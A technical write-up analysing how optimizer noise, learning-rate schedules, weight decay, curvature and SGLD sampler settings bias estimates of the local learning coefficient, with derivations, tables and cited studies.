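A physical system in equilibrium at temperature $T$ occupies a state with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}/T}$. If the optimizer behaves this way, with the loss as its energy, then each direction in which the loss is quadratic has an average excess loss of $T/2$. This matches the calculation above if $T = \eta C/(2b)$ and $C$ is the same in every direction.

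The SGLD sampler has a distribution of the same form, with temperature $1/(n\beta)$, and its average excess loss is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. By the same argument, the optimizer's average excess loss is $\lambda T$, even at a degenerate minimum. With weak localization and a long chain, the expected estimate is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\lambda] \approx \lambda - n\beta\,\lambda T = \lambda\,(1 - n\beta T).$$

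If $n\beta T = 0.2$, a minimum with $\lambda = 50$ gives an average estimate of 40, and halving the learning rate raises it to 45 even though the network has learned nothing new. At $n\beta T = 1$, the checkpoint is a typical draw from the sampler's own distribution, so the sampled loss equals the checkpoint's loss on average and the average estimate is zero. At higher $T$ it is negative. Localization changes the factor for each quadratic direction to $1 - (2-x)\,n\beta T$, so strong localization can double the relative error.

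Under this formula, the estimates for all checkpoints at the same learning rate shrink in the same proportion, so comparisons between them remain valid. This depends on the optimizer actually being thermal.

### How strong the thermal assumption is

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, prove that the steady distribution of SGD follows the training loss only if the gradient noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. In the deep networks they measured, the rank of the noise covariance was about 1% of the number of weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists a second condition, a non-degenerate loss. This condition is a problem here because the LLC is estimated in order to study degenerate minima.

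The noise tends to be stronger in steeper directions. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a linear model on fixed features, the noise covariance lies between two multiples of the Hessian. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a positive correlation between the noise covariance and the Hessian in various layers of diffusion models.

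If $C = ch$ for some constant $c$, the variance of the offset becomes $\eta c/(2b)$ in every direction, a result that *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (2020) gives for $c = 1$. The excess loss in a direction is then proportional to its curvature, and the total reduction in the estimate is at most

$$n\beta\,\frac{\eta c}{4b}\operatorname{tr} H.$$

The optimizer's height above a minimum depends on the trace of the Hessian, not on $\lambda$. Estimates at two minima with equal $\lambda$ but different traces would therefore have different biases, and noise could reverse the order of the estimates.

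In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) find that the weights never settle in nearly flat directions, where their variance keeps growing with the number of steps. Experiments on vision and language models showed a clear separation between these directions and those in which the weights stay confined. Ignashin and colleagues also cite earlier measurements in which the weights fluctuated less in flatter directions, whereas a thermal system would fluctuate more in them. This seems to me the most direct evidence against the assumption, though drift along a nearly flat direction adds little excess loss.

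Some networks also have occasional very large gradient errors. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), this heavy-tailed noise allows long jumps through parameter space. A checkpoint saved just after such a jump could give a much lower estimate than neighboring checkpoints.

By contrast, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that late in training SGD approaches a tempered Bayesian posterior, which is a thermal distribution, even near degenerate minima. They assume large batches and approximate this late noise by a single number at each location. But that number sets the temperature and depends on the local learning coefficient, so even in their account different minima need not share the same factor of $1 - n\beta T$.

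The formula is best used for rough sizes. Both noise models predict that, around a fixed minimum, a higher learning rate increases the excess loss and lowers the estimate.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum raises the temperature. Mandt and colleagues show that SGD with momentum coefficient $m$ has the same steady spread as plain SGD with a learning rate of $\eta/(1-m)$, so the usual coefficient of 0.9 multiplies the excess loss by ten. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) argues that momentum can also permit a larger learning rate. Runs with different momentum are therefore hard to compare by $\eta$ alone.

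When noise dominates the gradient, the quantity that Adam divides each step by is about $\sqrt{C/b}$, so the effective learning rate becomes $\eta/\sqrt{C/b}$. Substituting this into the SGD result gives an excess loss of about

$$\tfrac14\,\eta\sqrt{C/b}$$

per direction. (This treats Adam's rescaling as acting separately on each curvature direction, which is only roughly true.) The excess is still proportional to the learning rate, but quadrupling the batch size only halves it. Adam's momentum makes no difference to the steady spread, because Adam averages recent gradients instead of adding them up.

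If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, the excess under Adam grows as the square root of curvature. Adam therefore spreads the excess more evenly than SGD does, and so behaves somewhat more like a thermal system.

### The valley and the loss drop during decay

A warmup-stable-decay schedule has a long constant phase and a short decay. Under this schedule, a language model's loss falls slowly, then drops sharply as the learning rate decays. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by picturing the loss as a steep-sided valley with a river running gently down its floor.

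Their simplest example is $L = \tfrac12 h w_1^2 - w_2$. Noise keeps $w_1$ bouncing between the sides of the valley, while $w_2$ moves steadily downstream. A high learning rate makes the bouncing larger and the progress faster. The bouncing hides some of the progress, and reducing the learning rate reveals it by letting the weights fall to the floor. For a straight river and isotropic noise, Wen and colleagues prove that the height above the floor is proportional to the learning rate. (Their printed constant is twice the one derived here, but the proportionality is the same.)

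They tested this picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained at a constant learning rate, saving checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. Along the straight line between these checkpoints, the loss fell and then rose again, as if the checkpoints lay on opposite sides of a valley. They then went back to the 20-billion-token checkpoint and decayed the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens. Along the line from that checkpoint to the end of the decay, the loss fell smoothly all the way. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) adds plots of the loss at several points during decay, which show a valley at the start and only a basin at the end.

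Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, put numbers on the drop. They trained GPT-2 small, also with 124 million parameters, using Adam for 10,000 steps. The learning rate stayed at 0.0006 until the last 1,000 steps, when it fell to a final value $\eta_{\min}$ that differed between runs. Except at small $\eta_{\min}$, the final validation loss followed

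$$3.145 + 110\,\eta_{\min}.$$

On this line, reducing the learning rate from 0.0006 to 0.00006 lowers the loss by 0.059, and extrapolating to zero gives a reduction of 0.066. All runs had the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the difference.

An excess loss of 0.066 could lower an LLC estimate by at most 1.4 at $n\beta = 21.7$, or by about 21,000 at $n\beta = 324{,}000$. Whether the reduction matters depends on how many directions share the excess. Liu and colleagues infer about 5 million valley directions, or 4% of the parameters, from the slope and the measured gradient noise. If each direction contributed its full $\tfrac12$ to $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ would be about 2.5 million, and even a reduction of 21,000 would be less than 1% of it.

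However, that count assumes the excess is equal in every valley direction. If a few steep directions hold most of it, the relative error could be much larger, especially since localization often leaves steep directions as the main contributors to the estimate. The bound of 1.4 at $n\beta = 21.7$ still applies and would be a few percent of an estimate of 50. The problem is therefore likely to be worst at high $n\beta$, or in small models trained with much noisier updates.

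A change in the training data can also lower the loss during decay. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a language model whose developers increased the share of high-quality text to 30% in the decay phase. They attribute the sharp fall in loss to the new data. Decay can also change what the model learns. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a synthetic language of cities and residents' names, decay reduced the loss mostly on cities whose residents had unpredictable names. The average loss on cities with predictable names for their residents was slightly higher than with a constant learning rate.

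### Signal learning and noise forgetting

The functional scaling law, developed by Li and colleagues in 2025, gives a more exact account of how a whole schedule affects the loss. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, write the excess loss at step $k$, up to constant factors, as

$$S(t_k) + \sum_{j<k} K(t_k - t_j)\,\eta_j^2.$$

Here $t_k$, the intrinsic time, is the sum of all learning rates up to step $k$. The first term, signal learning, is the error left because the model has not finished learning the target. It falls as intrinsic time grows. The second term is the noise left from earlier steps. Each step $j$ adds noise in proportion to $\eta_j^2$, and the kernel $K$ gives the fraction that remains after the later steps.

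Noise along a direction with curvature $h$ decays as $e^{-2ht}$, so it decays quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. Summed over a wide range of curvatures, these exponentials produce a power-law decay, so some old noise persists for a long time. A lower learning rate adds less new noise but also makes old noise decay more slowly.

In kernel regression both terms count as excess loss, because there is only one minimum and any unlearned signal is distance from it. An SGLD chain recovers them unequally. Its gradient step is equivalent to an SGD step with learning rate $\epsilon n\beta/2$, and summing this rate over the chain's steps gives its intrinsic time. With the settings that Hoogland and colleagues used, the intrinsic time is about 2.2 for the two-layer language model and 50 for the regression transformer. For the ResNet18 runs of Lau and colleagues, it is about 1.4. Plain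 SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 would reach 2.2 in 22 steps. A chain this short can undo recent noise in steep directions, but it will recover very little of the signal that training will take thousands of steps to learn.

Li and colleagues (2026) also work out when the learning rate should fall. For easy tasks, the best schedule lowers it from the start. For hard tasks, the best schedule keeps it at the highest stable value for most of training and lowers it only near the end. The noise bias in $\hat\lambda$ should change with the learning rate. An early, gradual decay spreads the resulting rise in $\hat\lambda$ across the whole curve, where it could easily be mistaken for slow learning, while a late decay concentrates it in a short window.

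### When the noise disappears

All of this assumes that the gradient noise persists, which it may not if the network can fit every training example exactly. At such a solution, each example's gradient is zero, so every minibatch gradient is also zero and there is no noise to move the weights.

A formula from Ignashin and colleagues shows what happens on the way there. They let the curvature, as well as the gradient, vary between minibatches. If the curvature has variance $\Gamma$, the steady variance of the offset is

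$$V = \frac{\eta C/b}{h(2-\eta h) - \eta\Gamma}.$$

With an exact fit, $C = 0$ at the minimum, so if the denominator is positive, the offset shrinks to zero. If the learning rate is too high, the denominator is negative and the fluctuations grow until the optimizer leaves the region where the loss is quadratic.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) observed both outcomes in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*. They trained small and large convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps, using plain SGD at fixed learning rates. They defined temperature by how much the loss changed relative to the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely the weights spread. In the small network, which couldn't fit all the images, the temperature stayed positive and rose with the learning rate. In the large network, it fell towards zero at low learning rates. At moderate learning rates, between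 0.001 and 0.01, even the large network settled at a loss above its minimum.

Language-model pretraining usually resembles the small network. Text is unpredictable, so even the best possible model assigns some probability to words that don't come next. A model trained in a single pass also sees each example only once, so it has little chance to memorize which word came next.

The synthetic language of Wen and colleagues illustrates this. For a city whose residents have name $j$ with probability $P_j$, the curvatures of the loss at the minimum add up to $1 - \sum_j P_j^2$. The gradient for one resident is the predicted distribution minus the name that occurred, and its total variance is the same. Two equally common names give 0.5, a 99-to-1 split gives about 0.02, and a fully predictable city gives 0. The uncertain cities therefore form the steep sides of the valley and produce most of the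 noise.

An exact fit doesn't remove the bias as completely under Adam. Adam divides the gradients by a quantity that shrinks with them, so its steps can stay large. Liu and colleagues analyze a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient. In their formula, the weights still fluctuate with a standard deviation of about $0.63\eta$ when the noise is zero. The excess loss is then proportional to $\eta^2$, so it is usually tiny but still falls when the learning rate does.

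### What to expect in each phase

During **warmup**, the rising learning rate should push $\hat\lambda$ down. But the network is learning fast, often far from any minimum, and Mandt and colleagues warn that their assumptions often fail in this early search phase. We therefore can't predict whether the estimate will rise or fall. If it rises, learning or a change in curvature has outweighed the growing noise.

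A second warmup is easier to interpret. Wen and colleagues propose a schedule that returns to a high learning rate after each decay and continues from the decayed weights. Raising the learning rate at that point should lower $\hat\lambda$ quickly, with little or no loss of learned structure.

In the **constant phase**, a direction settles in about $1/(\eta h)$ steps. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (Liu and Hu, 2025) uses the same separation of speeds: steep directions reach equilibrium quickly, while flat ones govern the slow descent. Once the steep directions have settled, the noise bias should be roughly constant, so a lasting change in $\hat\lambda$ is more likely to reflect learning or a change in curvature. The bias is not perfectly constant, though. In the diffusion models mentioned above, gradient noise and sharpness both decreased during training, which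 by itself would slowly raise the estimate.

During **decay**, the excess loss falls and $\hat\lambda$ should rise towards the value at the minimum. If the learning rate falls slowly enough, the excess in each direction stays proportional to it, so $\hat\lambda$ plotted against $\eta$ should be a straight line. A fast decay breaks this relation. Liu and colleagues show that at each step the excess loss $E$ changes by

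$$-2\eta h\,\big(E - E_{\text{steady}}(\eta)\big),$$

where $E_{\text{steady}}(\eta)$ is the value it would eventually reach at the current learning rate. The table below applies this to plain SGD whose learning rate falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over 1,000 steps, starting from a settled state.

| Curvature | Steps to settle at $\eta = 0.1$ | Excess loss left after decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
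| 0.1 | 100 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 75% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 97% |

Flat directions barely move before the learning rate reaches zero. How much excess loss this leaves depends on how the noise distributed it across directions. If these four directions began with equal excess loss, as in a thermal system, 52% of the total would remain, but only 11% would if the excess were proportional to curvature. In practice the estimate may rise almost as far as it would after a slower decay, because a short SGLD chain can't lower the loss much along the flat directions.

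The GPT-2 runs give some evidence that the weights did not fully settle. The final loss was lowest when the learning rate ended at about 0.00005, and decaying it further made the loss higher. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate decaying too fast for the weights to keep up.

**Just after decay**, the noise bias should be at its smallest, though not zero if the schedule ends at a nonzero learning rate. Wen and colleagues ended their runs at a tenth of the peak learning rate, which would leave about a tenth of the steady excess. If training continues at this low rate, the flatter directions keep settling and $\hat\lambda$ may slowly rise further. If the learning rate reaches zero, the weights stop moving and any remaining offset is permanent.

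### The offset from weight decay

Weight decay leaves the optimizer above a minimum of the loss $L$ even when the noise is gone. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which in plain SGD amounts to minimizing $L(w) + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the decay. The LLC estimator normally uses $L$ alone, and a minimum of the penalized loss is generally not a minimum of $L$.

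Suppose the minimum of $L$ along one direction lies at a distance $a$ from the origin. The weight settles where the two pulls balance, $h(w-a) + \kappa w = 0$, so its offset is

$$u = -\frac{\kappa a}{h+\kappa},$$

and the excess loss is

$$\frac{h\kappa^2a^2}{2(h+\kappa)^2}.$$

The learning rate appears in neither expression. The excess loss is small in steep directions, because the weight stays near the minimum, and in very flat ones, because the loss barely rises even when the weight moves far. The excess is largest when $h = \kappa$, where it equals $\kappa a^2/8$.

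For example, with $\kappa = 0.1$, $a = 0.1$ and $h = 1$, the excess loss is 0.00004. This lowers the estimate by at most 0.001 at $n\beta = 21.7$, but by up to 13 at $n\beta = 324{,}000$. The direction that causes this error should contribute $\tfrac12$ to the estimate.

AdamW, a version of Adam, applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so $\kappa w$ balances the rescaled gradient. The same formulas hold approximately if $\kappa$ is multiplied by the typical size of a minibatch gradient in that direction. Liu and colleagues measured a gradient noise of about 0.00007 per weight in GPT-2 small, which would make the effective $\kappa$ thousands of times smaller than the nominal one. The offset can therefore be much smaller under AdamW than under SGD with the same nominal $\kappa$.

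It also takes time to appear. In flat directions, weight decay acts over about $1/(\eta\kappa)$ steps, or nearly 17,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0006 and $\kappa = 0.1$. A shorter run ends before the weights in these directions have balanced, and they stop wherever they are as the learning rate approaches zero.

Weight decay also affects the noise. It pulls a network that fits its data exactly away from that fit, so the individual gradients are no longer all zero and some noise returns. In networks with normalization layers, it can change the effective learning rate by changing the size of the weights. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) treats temperature as a function of the learning rate and weight decay. It also cites work that assigns each layer its own temperature. If so, estimates for different parts of one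 network could have different biases at the same checkpoint.

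## How curvature and sampler settings move the estimate

Even when a checkpoint is exactly at a minimum, the estimate can change while $\lambda$ stays the same. Two bowls with the same number of quadratic directions have the same $\lambda$, however steep they are. But a sampler run at a finite temperature for a finite number of steps returns a higher estimate for the steeper bowl.

### Curvature at an exact minimum

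Start the chain at the minimum and follow one direction with curvature $h$. The loss and the pull towards the checkpoint both push the weight back, so after $t$ small steps its variance is $(1 - e^{-\epsilon(n\beta h+\gamma)t})/(n\beta h+\gamma)$. Multiplying this by $\tfrac12 n\beta h$ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}\left(1 - e^{-\epsilon(n\beta h+\gamma)t}\right).$$

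The two cases solved earlier are a long chain, where the bracket is 1, and a chain too short for the pull to matter, where the contribution is $\tfrac12(1-e^{-\epsilon n\beta h t})$. In both, the contribution rises with curvature and levels off at $\tfrac12$. A direction contributes close to $\tfrac12$ only if its curvature $h$ is well above both $\gamma/(n\beta)$ and $1/(\epsilon n\beta t)$. If $h$ is well below the larger of these thresholds, the contribution is proportional to $h$.

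The table applies this to the three published settings compared earlier, ignoring the error from finite steps. The theoretical contribution is 0.5 in every case.

| Setting | Larger threshold | $h=0.1$ | $h=1$ | $h=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.38, from chain length | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Regression transformer | 0.20, from localization | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Two-layer language model | 4.6, from localization | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

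If the curvature of a direction rises from 1 to 10 during training, its contribution to the estimate almost quadruples with the language model's sampler settings but grows by less than a tenth with the ResNet18 settings. The same change in a network can therefore look like a large increase in complexity in one paper and almost no increase in another.

### The ResNet18 settings

In the ResNet18 chains of Lau and colleagues, only the last 300 of 3,000 steps count, so the average sample comes after about 2,850 steps. This makes $\epsilon n\beta t$ about 2.6, and each direction contributes

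$$\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-2.6h}\right),$$

which is about $1.3h$ when $h$ is well below 0.4. The pull towards the checkpoint plays almost no part, because at $\gamma=1$ it needs millions of steps to act.

A direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.013 to the estimate. It would contribute 0.49 at equilibrium, but the chain would need about 240,000 steps to get within 10% of that value.

Summed over all the flat directions, the contribution is 1.3 times their share of the Hessian trace. The estimate therefore resembles an older family of flatness measures, which add Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the weights and record how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues note that this rise is roughly $\tfrac12\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}H$. They distinguish their estimator from these measures because, as they correctly say, the posterior around a degenerate minimum is not Gaussian. But along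 directions where the loss has barely constrained the chain, the chain's spread is still Gaussian, with variance $\epsilon t = 0.00057$. Substituting this variance for $\sigma^2$ and multiplying the rise by $n\beta$ gives the same $1.3\operatorname{tr}H$.

The main theoretical advantage of $\lambda$ over the Hessian trace is that $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates for the weights. For example, the minima of $L = 0.005\,(w_1w_2-1)^2$ form a curve with one flat and one quadratic direction at every point, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ everywhere along it. The curvature across the curve is 0.02 at $(1,1)$ and 0.0425 at $(2,\tfrac12)$. The product $w_1w_2$ is the same at both points, but the estimate of $\lambda$ with the ResNet18 settings is 0.026 at the first and 0.053 at the second.

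Lau and colleagues validated the estimator on deep linear networks, under conditions much easier for the sampler. For those chains $\epsilon n\beta t$ was between about 40 and 340, depending on the size of the network, against 2.6 for ResNet18. They also drew the inputs uniformly from $-10$ to $10$, which gives them a variance of 33, and curvature in a linear network is proportional to the square of the input scale. Good agreement with theory on the linear networks therefore doesn't show that the ResNet18 chains were long enough.

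Estimates from short chains are least accurate at the most degenerate minima. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) computes exact coefficients for small networks with two free weights and polynomial activations, and compares them with SGLD estimates made with one fixed set of sampler settings. Every completed estimate was too low. With squared activations, the error grew from 9.7% for one layer to 75.2% for five.

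This would happen if the chains did not explore far enough. The five-layer loss behaves like a 62nd power in one direction and a 124th power in another, which gives $\lambda = 1/62 + 1/124 = 3/124$. Such a loss is almost zero until a weight approaches 1. The chains took 10,000 steps of size 0.00001, enough for a free weight to move about 0.3, so most samples did not reach the region where the loss rises. The true coefficients for one and five layers differ by a factor of 31, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 110. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that SGLD is sensitive to its settings, so tuning might have reduced the error.

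### How the learning rate limits curvature

The learning rate directly affects curvature during training, so curvature matters more than it would if it stayed constant. On a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight's offset from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, and the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum, landing farther away each time.

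Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that when networks are trained on the full dataset at each step, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches this limit, $2/\eta$. It then hovers at or just above that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly. The curvature can rise very far when the limit doesn't constrain it. In an image classifier that they trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, it went from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

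They also trained a network at a learning rate of $\eta = 2/200$ until its largest curvature levelled off near 200, then cut the rate to $2/300$ at step 6,000. The curvature immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300.

This pattern describes full-batch gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues say that under minibatch SGD the largest curvature doesn't settle at any particular value, although higher learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. A momentum coefficient of 0.9 raises the limit to $3.8/\eta$. Sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

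With the cross-entropy loss, curvature usually falls again late in training. In a two-class problem, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This derivative drops about tenfold when $p$ rises from 99% to 99.9%. If a network classifies its training data almost perfectly, the estimate could therefore fall just because the network has become more confident.

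Adam rescales each weight's step, so its limit applies to the preconditioned curvature, which is the curvature after the same rescaling. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) puts this limit at $38/\eta$ for Adam's usual settings with full batches. The raw curvature usually keeps rising even at a constant learning rate, because Adam takes smaller steps in the steep directions. Plain SGLD doesn't rescale its steps, so its estimates respond to the raw curvature. This alone could make the estimate drift upwards throughout the constant phase of a run trained with Adam.

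Recent measurements on language models mostly show curvature rising during decay. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, trained GPT-style models using AdamW and a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The largest preconditioned curvature fell during warmup, stayed near its limit in the constant phase and rose again in decay. For large models, they also propose a measure that needs less compute, taking five or six forward passes. It equals 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. This measure changed in a similar way during training.

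Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared learning-rate schedules in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Models whose learning rate decayed ended in sharper regions, as measured by the Hessian trace, than models whose learning rate stayed constant to the end.

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian are high at the start of pretraining and then drop sharply, and that the loss curve along a random direction widens as training proceeds. It recommends a longer warmup for a higher peak learning rate, so that the rate stays low until the curvature has fallen. If the estimate falls during this period, it may reflect the widening rather than a more degenerate solution.

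### The predicted rise after decay

Suppose decay multiplies every nonzero curvature by a factor $r$ and leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. Steep directions already contribute $\tfrac12$, so they add nothing more, but the contribution of flat directions grows by a factor of about $r$.

For example, a quadratic minimum with 100 directions of curvature 10 and 10,000 of curvature 0.01 has $\lambda=5{,}050$. With the ResNet18 settings, the steep directions contribute 50 to the estimate and the flat ones 130, for a total of 180. If every curvature doubles, the steep directions still contribute 50, but the flat ones contribute 257. The estimate rises 70% to 307, even though $\lambda$ hasn't changed.

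The size of the effect depends on which directions sharpen. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent holds the largest curvature near 20, and cutting the rate tenfold would let it rise to 200. With the ResNet18 settings, the estimate for a direction is 0.50 at either curvature. So measurements of the largest curvature, including those of Kalra and colleagues, don't by themselves show that the estimate will rise. Yano and colleagues measured the trace, which includes the flat directions, but a few steep ones may account for most of it.

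The closest evidence comes from *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), which measures how much a model's predictions change when Gaussian noise is added to its weights. Adding this noise is nearly what a short SGLD chain does. In two language models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, the change in predictions stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and grew dramatically once the rate fell. Because the noise reaches all the weights at once, this result makes a rise in $\hat\lambda$ during decay likely, though the paper does not estimate the LLC.

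How large $r$ becomes also depends on how long the decay lasts. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold, but the curvature grows only while the weights keep changing, and they change less per step as the rate falls. If training continues at a low constant rate after the decay, the curvature may keep rising for a long time and raise the estimate with it, but both stop changing if the rate reaches zero.

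The shrinking offset also raises the estimate in the same phase, but by a limited amount. In the experiments of Yano and colleagues, the models trained at a constant rate finished with a validation loss 0.071 above the best decayed model's at 1 billion parameters and 0.127 above it at 8 billion. If the whole gap were excess loss, removing it would raise an estimate at $n\beta=21.7$ by at most 1.5 for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger. The rise from curvature is limited only by $\lambda$ itself, since it depends on the number of flat directions.

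### One set of sampler settings for a whole run

Researchers usually choose the sampler settings in a calibration run and keep them for every checkpoint, as Lau and colleagues did for ResNet18. This is a reasonable way to keep estimates comparable, because changing $n\beta$ or $\gamma$ changes the estimate. However, a step size that suits one curvature may not suit another.

SGLD's gradient step has an effective learning rate of $\epsilon n\beta/2$, so the sampler becomes unstable above a curvature of about $4/(\epsilon n\beta)$. This limit is about 4,300 for the ResNet18 settings, 200 for the regression transformer and 180 for the language model. While the training learning rate is above $\epsilon n\beta/2$, full-batch gradient descent keeps the curvature near or below the sampler's limit. Once the learning rate decays below that value, the curvature can exceed the limit, so a sampler that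 worked throughout the constant phase can fail at the end of decay.

The estimate goes wrong before the chain diverges. With weak localization and full gradients, the finite-step formula derived earlier gives these contributions for a direction that should contribute 0.5:

| $\epsilon n\beta h$ | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 |
| 4 or more | diverges |

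If the curvature triples from a point where $\epsilon n\beta h=1$, the contribution to the estimate also triples, and the output may still look normal. If the curvature quadruples, the chain diverges. Discarding diverged chains removes the worst errors but keeps the inflated estimates from chains just below the divergence limit.

Reducing the step size avoids this at the cost of slower exploration. To keep the error in the steepest direction near 10%, $\epsilon n\beta h$ should be at most about 0.4 there. To reach 95% of the settled value in the flattest direction that matters, $\epsilon n\beta h t$ should be at least 3. Combining the two conditions gives

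$$t \gtrsim 7.5\,\frac{h_{\max}}{h_{\min}}.$$

The chain needs about 7,500 steps when curvatures range from 0.01 to 10, and 750,000 when they range from 0.001 to 100. Few researchers could run that many steps at every checkpoint, so in practice the chain leaves out the flattest directions. Whenever training changes the curvature, it also changes which directions the chain leaves out.

Unfinished burn-in is also not always visible in the loss trace. In the example with 10,000 flat directions, the estimate would climb from about 173 to 187 over the last 300 steps of the chain, far below the true value of 5,050. That climb corresponds to a rise of only 0.003 in the loss, which minibatch noise could easily hide.

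### The acceptance-rate diagnostic

The acceptance probability that Lau and colleagues use to tune the step size comes from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes the same kind of step as SGLD, from $w$ to $w'$, and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(w')\,q(w\mid w')}{\pi(w)\,q(w'\mid w)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the density the chain should sample, and $q(w'\mid w)$ is the density for proposing $w'$ from $w$. The ratio would be 1 with infinitely small steps, but numerical error moves it away from that value. Lau and colleagues accept every SGLD step and use the average acceptance probability only as a diagnostic. They suggest computing it on perhaps one step in twenty.

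An average acceptance probability below the recommended range of 0.9 to 0.95 means the steps are too large. The appendix that recommends this range mistakenly gives the opposite advice, which is to increase the step size below the range and decrease it above. Its formula for $q$ is also for injected noise of variance $2\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ needs to be halved in that formula to match the SGLD update given earlier.

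The quadratic model helps explain what the target range guarantees. With weak localization, the logarithm of the ratio for one direction is

$$-\frac{\epsilon(n\beta h)^2}{8}\left(w'^2-w^2\right).$$

When the chain has settled and uses full gradients, and there are many directions, the sum of these terms is roughly Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tfrac1{16}\sum(\epsilon n\beta h)^3$. An average acceptance of 0.95 corresponds to $\sum(\epsilon n\beta h)^3\approx0.3$, and an average of 0.9 corresponds to about 1.4.

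The cube makes the diagnostic sensitive to steep directions and almost insensitive to flat ones. A thousand directions with $\epsilon n\beta h=0.1$ give a sum of 1, and the estimator overstates the contribution of each by less than 3%. A single direction with $\epsilon n\beta h=1$ gives the same sum, but the estimator overstates its contribution by a third. Ten thousand directions flat enough for the chain to miss them entirely add practically nothing to the sum. An acceptance rate in the target range is therefore good evidence that the steps are not too large overall, but it doesn't show that the chain is long enough.

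The rate can also vary between networks at the same settings. Lau and colleagues plotted it for all their deep linear networks, most of which shared settings with others of similar size, and found a tail of low values. They attributed the spread to differences in local geometry, which also varies between neighbourhoods of one network. It would therefore make sense to check the rate at several checkpoints, some from before the decay and some from after, instead of only in the calibration run.

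### Comparing samplers where the answer is known

To compare samplers, Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 random deep linear networks in each of four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, and started the chains at exact minima with known local learning coefficients. They ran each chain for 50,000 steps and kept the last tenth.

One of the five samplers is plain SGLD. RMSPropSGLD, described earlier, rescales each weight's step. AdamSGLD does this and also averages the gradient. SGHMC and SGNHT give the chain momentum, and SGNHT also adjusts the friction as it runs.

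Hitchcock and Hoogland plot each sampler's relative error against step size. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but the samplers differed in how wide the range of good step sizes was and how much individual estimates scattered. In the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD had a wider range and less scatter, though their lead was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million. When the step was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned values orders of magnitude above $d/2$, the theoretical maximum. AdamSGLD got worse gradually, and its loss traces showed little sign of this.

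They also measured how often the estimates ranked two networks correctly by $\lambda$. The two adaptive samplers again did best, and their rankings became reliable at smaller step sizes than their absolute values did. This is encouraging for comparing checkpoints, but the networks differed widely in depth and width, and so in $\lambda$. Neighboring checkpoints of one network may differ in $\lambda$ by only a few percent, which would make them harder to rank.

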